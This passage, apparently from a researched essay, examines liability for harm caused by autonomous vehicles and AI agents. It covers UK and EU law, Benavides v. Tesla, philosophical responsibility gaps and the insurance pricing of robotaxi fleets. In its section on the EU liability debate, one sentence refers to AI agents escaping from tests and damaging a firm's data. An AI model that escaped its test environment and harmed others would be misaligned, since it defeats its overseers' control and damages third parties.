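After paying, the insurer can recover the money from whoever else is liable, such as the company that wrote the software, but it may then face the problems that the cyclist avoided. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. A producer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. An update sent to a two-year-old taxi could raise both problems, so the insurer might have to prove negligence. If one company writes the software, owns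 the taxis and buys the insurance, the insurer has nobody else to pursue and will probably raise the premium.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to have fully in force by the end of 2027, makes an authorised company answerable to the state for how its vehicles drive. Where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has duties too. The Transport Secretary can fine these companies, require changes (including to software), suspend an authorisation or order a company to compensate people. Giving the government false safety information is a crime. The cyclist gets her compensation under the 2018 Act, and the 2024 Act does not give her a new right to sue the authorised company.

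### The crash in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Its original wording covered products put on the market "after 9 December", and the old directive covered those from before that date, so neither applied to products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

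A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country missed the deadline for writing it into national law, the cyclist could not sue the taxi company under the directive. A court there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for being late.

DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive defines software as a product and that its preamble treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. A company that builds taxis only for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company can be liable even if it never sold a car. Volunteers who write free open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its taxi is liable if the code makes the taxi defective.

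A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any recall and the product's ability to keep learning. A later update that improves the product does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The taxi company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that the taxi was safe until the update.

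Which rules apply could still depend on when the taxi entered service. A taxi that entered service in January 2028 falls under the new rules. One that entered service in November 2026 remains under the 1985 rules, even if the company sent the faulty update in 2028. The cyclist could argue that the update was a new product, since the directive counts software as a product. Courts will have to decide whether that argument holds for a routine update to an old car.

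She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the directive, however, once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the recorder data and internal logs, and to present it in an understandable form. Disclosure is limited to protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the taxi was defective if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence it should
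- the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The company would deny that the turn was an obvious malfunction, since careful human drivers sometimes hit cyclists too. She might then rely on a broader rule, which requires the court to presume a defect, or its causal role, if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. This could make a large difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, but would add little in an English court, where "more likely than not" is already enough. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

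It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the taxi was under its control. A rare failure in a neural network might qualify, but the defence is hard to sustain if engineers can reproduce the crash in a simulator afterwards, because this suggests that someone could have found the fault beforehand. Member states may remove the defence by keeping existing national rules or, for particular kinds of product, by making new ones.

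She might not need the directive, because it leaves other national claims in place, including Germany's strict liability for the keeper of a car. She could claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which could then use the directive to recover the money from the manufacturer.

| Where she claims | What she must prove | Result if she is 20% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| California | Defect or negligence, and causation | 40,000 |
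| Virginia | Negligence and causation | Possibly nothing |
| Britain, from the insurer | The taxi caused the accident while driving itself | 40,000 |
| Germany, from the keeper's insurer | The taxi's operation injured her | About 40,000 |
| EU directive, from the manufacturer | Defect and causation, with the help of presumptions | Depends on national law, perhaps 40,000 |

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

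The leading American case about driving software concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but required the driver to watch the road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, drivers were instructed to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was seriously injured.

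Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The plaintiffs claimed that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. That distance would have left room to stop, since a car travelling at 62 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 55 metres. But a radar return doesn't show that the software recognised the Tahoe as something in the car's path, and McGee's foot was overriding the cruise control.

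Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to a jury. Stempel (2025) reports that Bloom allowed the warning claim partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

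The plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot's design was faulty because it worked on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. McGee's own record supported the complaint about attention. In three months, the car had switched Autopilot off 23 times because he ignored its warnings, including once on the day of the crash. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

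Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' experts had never identified a car from 2019 with all three of these features. That is a high standard for an alternative design. General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had two of the three, since it worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's attention. It is harder to fault Tesla for omitting the third, braking for objects beside the road, because a system that did this might often brake unnecessarily.

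Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. A driver who reaches for a phone at 62 mph might also have crashed without Autopilot. The plaintiffs needed the jury to believe that McGee looked away because he trusted the car. He testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, although Tesla points out that he knew it would not stop for a stop sign. He could have expected the car to ignore the sign and still brake for a vehicle in front of it.

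On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and McGee 67%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). It set compensation at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Under Florida law, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

The division of fault would have mattered less under the EU directive, which doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured bystander when a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. A company in Tesla's position would have owed the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts would probably have awarded far less than $129 million, and no punitive damages under the directive.

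Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports a discussion between Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson, neither of whom worked on the case. They pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. They also thought it mattered that the victims, Benavides and Angulo, were bystanders. In earlier cases, Tesla could say that the injured driver had accepted the terms of using Autopilot, but these victims had not agreed to those terms.

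#### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its sensor and computer data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Electrek (2025), in an account hostile to Tesla, reports from the trial transcript that McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and some logs, but said it had never received the full snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) states that Tesla had the data on its servers "all along".

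Tesla admitted this but called it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its staff had searched for the car's identification numbers, found no match in the index, and concluded that the snapshot had never arrived. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the data and that the company had steered a police investigator away from asking for it. They wanted the judge to find against Tesla without a trial, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective.

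In April 2025, Judge Bloom granted the plaintiffs' request for sanctions in part but did not end the case. According to Tesla's motion, she rejected the allegation of bad faith and found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, since they had the data before the trial. A different judge found "willful" violations by Tesla in another Florida lawsuit, as an Electrek report shows. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, wrongly attributes that finding to the trial judge in this case.

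The jury still heard a lot about the data. Judge Bloom decided that Tesla's handling of it could not justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla says this tainted the whole trial. It quotes Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, telling the press that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Her opinion is not evidence of what the jurors thought, but Tesla's objection is serious because a company's conduct after a crash is weak evidence of whether the car was defective before it.

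#### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

On 9 July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber argues that carmakers will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for omitting others. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

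| Possible outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
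| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Tesla multiplies only its own share of the compensation. If the court used the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the jury's punitive award would stand.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of misconduct comparable to manslaughter. Evidence can support a finding of defective design without meeting that standard, particularly when the driver had been warned many times. In 2025 a state appeals court ruled out punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, whose facts Tesla calls "materially identical".

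A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but the case shows that the cyclist's lawyers would look for evidence of use outside the design domain, earlier warnings and hidden data. A driverless taxi would also have no driver to share the blame, as McGee did when he was assigned 67% of it.

### When a software agent loses money

An injured cyclist has a claim in all three systems, but someone whose software agent loses money may have no claim outside the contract. If an agent that pays invoices sends €40,000 to the wrong account, the EU directive covers the agent as a product but not the loss, because only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage.

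| What a faulty agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong medicine, which injures the user | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a firm's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
| Sends a person's savings to a stranger | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Books a flight for the wrong month | No, for the same reason |

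People can claim financial losses that result from covered damage. A cyclist who breaks her leg in a crash can claim her lost wages, but a commuter who loses a day's pay because the crash closed the road cannot.

American and English courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. One reason is that such losses can spread without limit, as when one closed road delays thousands of people. This reason is less convincing for a misdirected payment, which has one victim and a known amount. The better argument is that the customer and the supplier can decide in their contract who bears the risk.

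The supplier usually writes the contract. Business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and limit compensation to the fees paid over the previous year. A firm that pays €200 a month for its agent could then recover at most €2,400 of its €40,000 loss. The directive forbids contracts from limiting liability to an injured person, but only for losses the directive covers. Separate EU and British laws on unfair terms give consumers some protection. Small firms have less, though an English court may strike out an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms.

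On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). American banks normally have to refund unauthorised transfers, but a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account. It is unclear whether an agent is a "person" under that rule. A customer could argue that they authorised the agent to pay one bill, not to empty the account, but would have to win that argument against the bank.

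People on the other side of a transaction may be better protected. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that uses an agent can therefore owe compensation for the agent's mistakes and be unable to recover it from the supplier.

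### The dispute over a European AI liability law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Both individuals and companies could have relied on the directive, including for financial losses where national law already allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

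The security incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

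The division only partly follows party lines. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, names Axel Voss as one of the members who have spoken of gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, according to Stanciuc.

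Kokalari's reply does not deal with compensation. Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but the fines don't go to the victims. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, as Anthropic's models did, and damages a European firm's customer database. The product liability directive wouldn't help, because the victim is a company and the data are used for professional purposes. The firm would have to prove under national law that the developer was careless, and it would need the developer's records to do so. The withdrawn 2022 proposal might have helped the firm obtain those records, but only if the agent counted as a high-risk system. An agent in an internal test might not, so reviving the proposal unchanged could fail to cover the incidents that restarted the debate.

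## Whether anyone is responsible, and who should pay

A new statute could close the gaps in European liability law. Some philosophers think a "responsibility gap" would remain, because a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates the usual rule with a candle. People blame the user if a properly used candle still burns down the house, but they blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes. Users learn from a product's instructions, written or implied, how it will behave, and this gives them control of it and responsibility for the results.

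Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer's algorithm was sound, but the lift had learned the settings that caused the delay while in use. It learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors.

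The argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The maker and operator of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. So neither of them deserves blame for what it does in that case.
4. The machine can't deserve blame either.
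5. So nobody does.

Matthias says little about the fourth step, but Sparrow (2007) defends it in *Killer Robots*. He describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander chose the mission but not the target. The army could destroy the aircraft or dock its wages, but Sparrow thinks neither would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. An army would then have to care as much about losing the machine as about losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

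Sparrow adds that fighting justly requires that somebody can answer for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them.

### The step that fails

The third step does not follow from the second if control over design, deployment or use is enough for blame. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he deserves blame for the bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the main one for anyone the machine injures.

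Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. They hold the commanders who arm child soldiers responsible for the killings that follow, because it is negligent to give a task to someone not quite competent to do it. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home can't escape blame by saying the learner could nearly drive.

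This reply applies better to driverless taxis than to Matthias's lift, because Waymo validates each version of its network before installing it. When a car hits someone, the company has therefore chosen to release the network that is driving.

A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that negligence requires a bad decision. Suppose a company tests its car thoroughly, describes the risks honestly and releases it because it is much safer than human drivers. The car then kills someone through an error that no reasonable test would have found. The company controlled the release, but releasing the car was the right decision, so blaming the company for the death would mean blaming it for bad luck.

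Simpson and Müller accept a gap of this kind. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They say the same of a weapon that occasionally kills a civilian, but only if it puts enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows.

This seems the best answer to the argument. Some harm will be nobody's fault, as with bridges and medicines, but a company can't establish that just by showing that its machine was unpredictable. Sparrow also accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame. He objects to weapons that typically have this result, so part of the disagreement is about how often it would happen. In Tempe, investigators used the car's data to identify choices that people at Uber had made, and better records should make such choices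 easier to find.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a robot does. An officer who agreed to this would have good reason to examine the robot first. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. The idea works better for compensation, since insurers already agree in advance to pay for accidents.

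### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame an operator who had little control, making the operator the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blaming the operator similarly protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The standard response to a stall is to lower the nose.

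The design of the aircraft made this harder. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, as though he had made a mistake. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

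Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. The reports gave less space to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and held them "solely and entirely responsible", Airways reports. The court said the companies should have dealt sooner with the known icing problem and inadequate pilot training. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found carelessness but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reports.

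The verdict supports Elish's view that the early coverage put too much blame on the pilots. It also shows that a moral crumple zone may not protect a company forever, although the conviction took 17 years and may be overturned on appeal. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, so a late conviction doesn't contradict her.

The case is weaker evidence that the pilots had almost no control. By Elish's own account, they had enough information to recover, and the remedy was a basic manoeuvre. "Solely and entirely" therefore seems too strong. The companies could deserve most of the blame for sending badly prepared pilots into a confusing emergency, and the pilots could still deserve some.

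Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software error gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no sign of the malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had faulted the manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed a "computer mistake" in its headline. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame straight after a well-publicised accident.

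Who is held responsible also depends on whether the public can see a person making a decision. Prosecutors charged only one person over the Tempe crash, Uber's test operator, whom video showed looking down. Driverless taxis have no operator on board, so the person most likely to be held responsible is now a remote assistant, such as the one who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

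### Blame and payment

The court fined each company in the Air France case €225,000, the maximum available. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died. A fine is not compensation, so a conviction can establish who did wrong without paying for anyone's loss.

Someone can also owe compensation when nobody did wrong. In Simpson and Müller's example, a company sells a malaria drug that rarely causes hallucinations. The company may be right to sell the drug because it prevents so much illness, and still owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look larger than it is. He himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

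Compensation doesn't replace blame, though. Sparrow argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. A company that only had to pay might also treat deaths as a running cost, so who pays affects safety as well as compensation.

| Who pays | Incentive to prevent harm | What the victim must prove | When compensation may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
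| Maker, under strict liability | Strong | The machine caused the harm | The maker is bankrupt |
| Maker, if its "computer driver" was careless | Strong up to the human standard | A careful person would have avoided the harm | The machine drove carefully |
| Compulsory insurer | Depends on the premium | The machine caused the harm, if the law requires no fault | The loss exceeds the policy limit |
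| No-fault fund | Weak with a flat levy | The machine was involved | The fund caps payments |
| The machine, as a legal person | Weak if it owns little | Depends on the law | The machine runs out of money |

**Strict liability for the maker**, in its purest form, would remove the need to prove a defect. The maker would pay for all the harm its machine caused, so it would gain from any improvement that cost less than the harm it prevented. *Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) raises the concern that liability could make manufacturers hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars. A carmaker that halves the number of crashes could lose money, because it would go from paying for very few of them to paying for all that remain.

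The maker can recover this cost through the price of the car or the ride, and the owner no longer has to insure a human driver. The cost may also be small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites 11 liability claims in 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. If the average claim cost $50,000, that would be about two cents a mile. But a single award as large as the one in *Benavides v. Tesla* could bankrupt a small company.

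**A duty of care for the "computer driver"** would let a court judge the software as if it were a person at the wheel. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) describes this as a legal fiction under which the manufacturer is liable for the software's negligence. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen) sets the standard as the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver. The cyclist in the earlier example would need to show only that such a driver would not have turned across her path.

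This standard could let a maker off too easily. If a radar could detect a pedestrian whom an attentive person would not see in the dark, a maker that left out the radar to save money might owe him nothing. Supporters can reply that he would be no worse off than if a careful human had hit him, and that jurors already know how to judge driving. A legislature could also keep product liability claims for crashes that only a machine could have avoided.

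Koopman and Widen also propose rules for sharing fault when the computer hands control to a person. A handover can easily create a moral crumple zone, because a driver who had two seconds' warning may look as though he was in charge when the car crashed.

**Compulsory insurance** can pay victims quickly, especially when the insurer has to pay without proof of fault, as in Britain. But a fully insured company has less reason to prevent crashes. Insurers can respond by making the company pay the first part of each claim, recovering money from a manufacturer at fault, and, if they can tell which fleets are dangerous, charging more to insure them.

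**A no-fault fund** would collect a levy from every company and pay anyone injured by an autonomous system. It would help people who can't identify the machine that hurt them or whose injury was nobody's fault. But a flat levy makes careful companies subsidise careless ones. Suppose two fleets each drive 100 million miles, one causes 10 injuries and the other 40, and the fund pays $50,000 per injury. Both fleets would pay 1.25 cents a mile, although the first costs the fund half a cent a mile and the second two cents. The fund could vary the levy with each fleet's record, but it would then have to estimate risk as an insurer does.

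**Legal personality** would make the machine itself liable for damages. Courts make companies pay even though companies can't suffer, so Sparrow's objection to punishing machines isn't decisive here. A more serious problem is that a machine owns nothing unless somebody gives it money. A maker could put $10,000 in its account, and a victim with $1 million in medical bills could collect no more than that from the machine. The law could require each machine to carry enough capital or insurance, but that requirement would protect victims just as well if the machine weren't a legal person.

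The British arrangement seems the most practical for cars, because it leaves disputes about software to companies that can afford experts. Its weak point is setting the premium, because insurers normally rely on years of claims from similar drivers, and a new fleet has no such record.

### Pricing a fleet with little history

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a small record with a larger one, called credibility weighting. Jang applies it to Waymo's crashes:

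estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × wider average

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the distance driven in one city. K is large when the crash rate within a city fluctuates a lot, because that makes a short record unreliable. It is small when crash rates differ greatly between cities, because the average of other cities is then a poor estimate of this city's rate.

The data cover 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The wider average is the rate for all four cities together, 5.59 crashes per million miles, not a human benchmark.

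| City | Crashes | Estimated miles | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how far a fleet must drive in a city before its own record counts for half of the estimate. None of the four cities had that many miles in the period. After only a million miles, a fleet's record would get a weight of less than 2%, so even a perfect record would hardly lower its premium.

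Austin shows the risk of blending. If its true rate is 10.15, an insurer that charged for 6.12 would collect only 60% of what it needed. But the 10.15 is doubtful, because Jang divided the total mileage among cities by their share of all Waymo miles driven through the end of 2025. That method understates the mileage of cities where the fleet has grown quickly. Waymo's published totals imply about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026, against Jang's 7.3 million for the eleven months to April. If the true distance was twice Jang's figure, Austin's rate was about 5, slightly below the average.

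An insurer also can't set a premium directly from the crash counts, because they include minor crashes and crashes that were someone else's fault. The earlier record had about 13 times as many reported crashes per mile as liability claims. Jang says an insurer would have to put claims into the formula instead. For a company with no driverless record at all, the insurer could start from the rate of claims against human drivers, but Waymo's low claim rate suggests that rate might be far too high.

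#### Entering a new city

When the fleet enters a new city, w is zero and the simple formula gives the average of the old cities. Jang tries to improve on this by giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one. Software compares their road networks, land use, population, commuting habits and past crashes. In this comparison, Boston is most like San Francisco, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix.

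| New city | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.35 |

An insurer should not use these predictions. All three are well below the rate in Phoenix, the safest of the existing cities, and nothing in the comparison explains why new cities should be so much safer. The likely cause is that the formula for new cities leaves out the adjustment for software version, which the model for existing cities includes. Restoring the adjustment for the software version involved in almost all the crashes would multiply the predictions by about six, to roughly 7 in Boston, 6 in Denver and 4 in Miami.

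The wide ranges are more informative. For Miami, the upper end is about 250 times the lower end, so any opening premium would be largely a guess. The insurer can revise the premium as the cars accumulate miles. In Jang's example, a first million miles in Miami without a crash cuts the prediction by more than half, and three crashes over that distance triple it.

There is also no evidence yet that matching similar cities works better than treating them all alike. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Allowing for differences between cities worked much better than assuming a single rate everywhere, but the similarity measure did not detectably improve the predictions. Simulations suggest it would take about twelve cities to detect a benefit, if there is one.

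#### What the premium can do for safety

Credibility weighting protects a new fleet from an unfair premium after one unlucky month, but it weakens the reward for driving better. If Waymo halved its crashes in Phoenix and nothing else changed, its blended rate there would fall by less than a quarter. If the company had to pay the first part of each claim, it would save money as soon as its crashes fell.

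Insurers would also need better data on software. One version label covers about 99% of the crashes in Jang's data, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular update made the cars worse. An insurer could demand the mileage and claims for every update as a condition of cover.

Even with those data, the insurer would face the risk that one faulty update could make many cars crash, a risk that hardly exists in ordinary motor insurance. Jang's model does not account for these clustered claims. Insurers would probably cap their losses from any one fault or pay other insurers to share them. A public no-fault fund could then cover victims' claims above the cap, so premiums would reflect each fleet's ordinary record.
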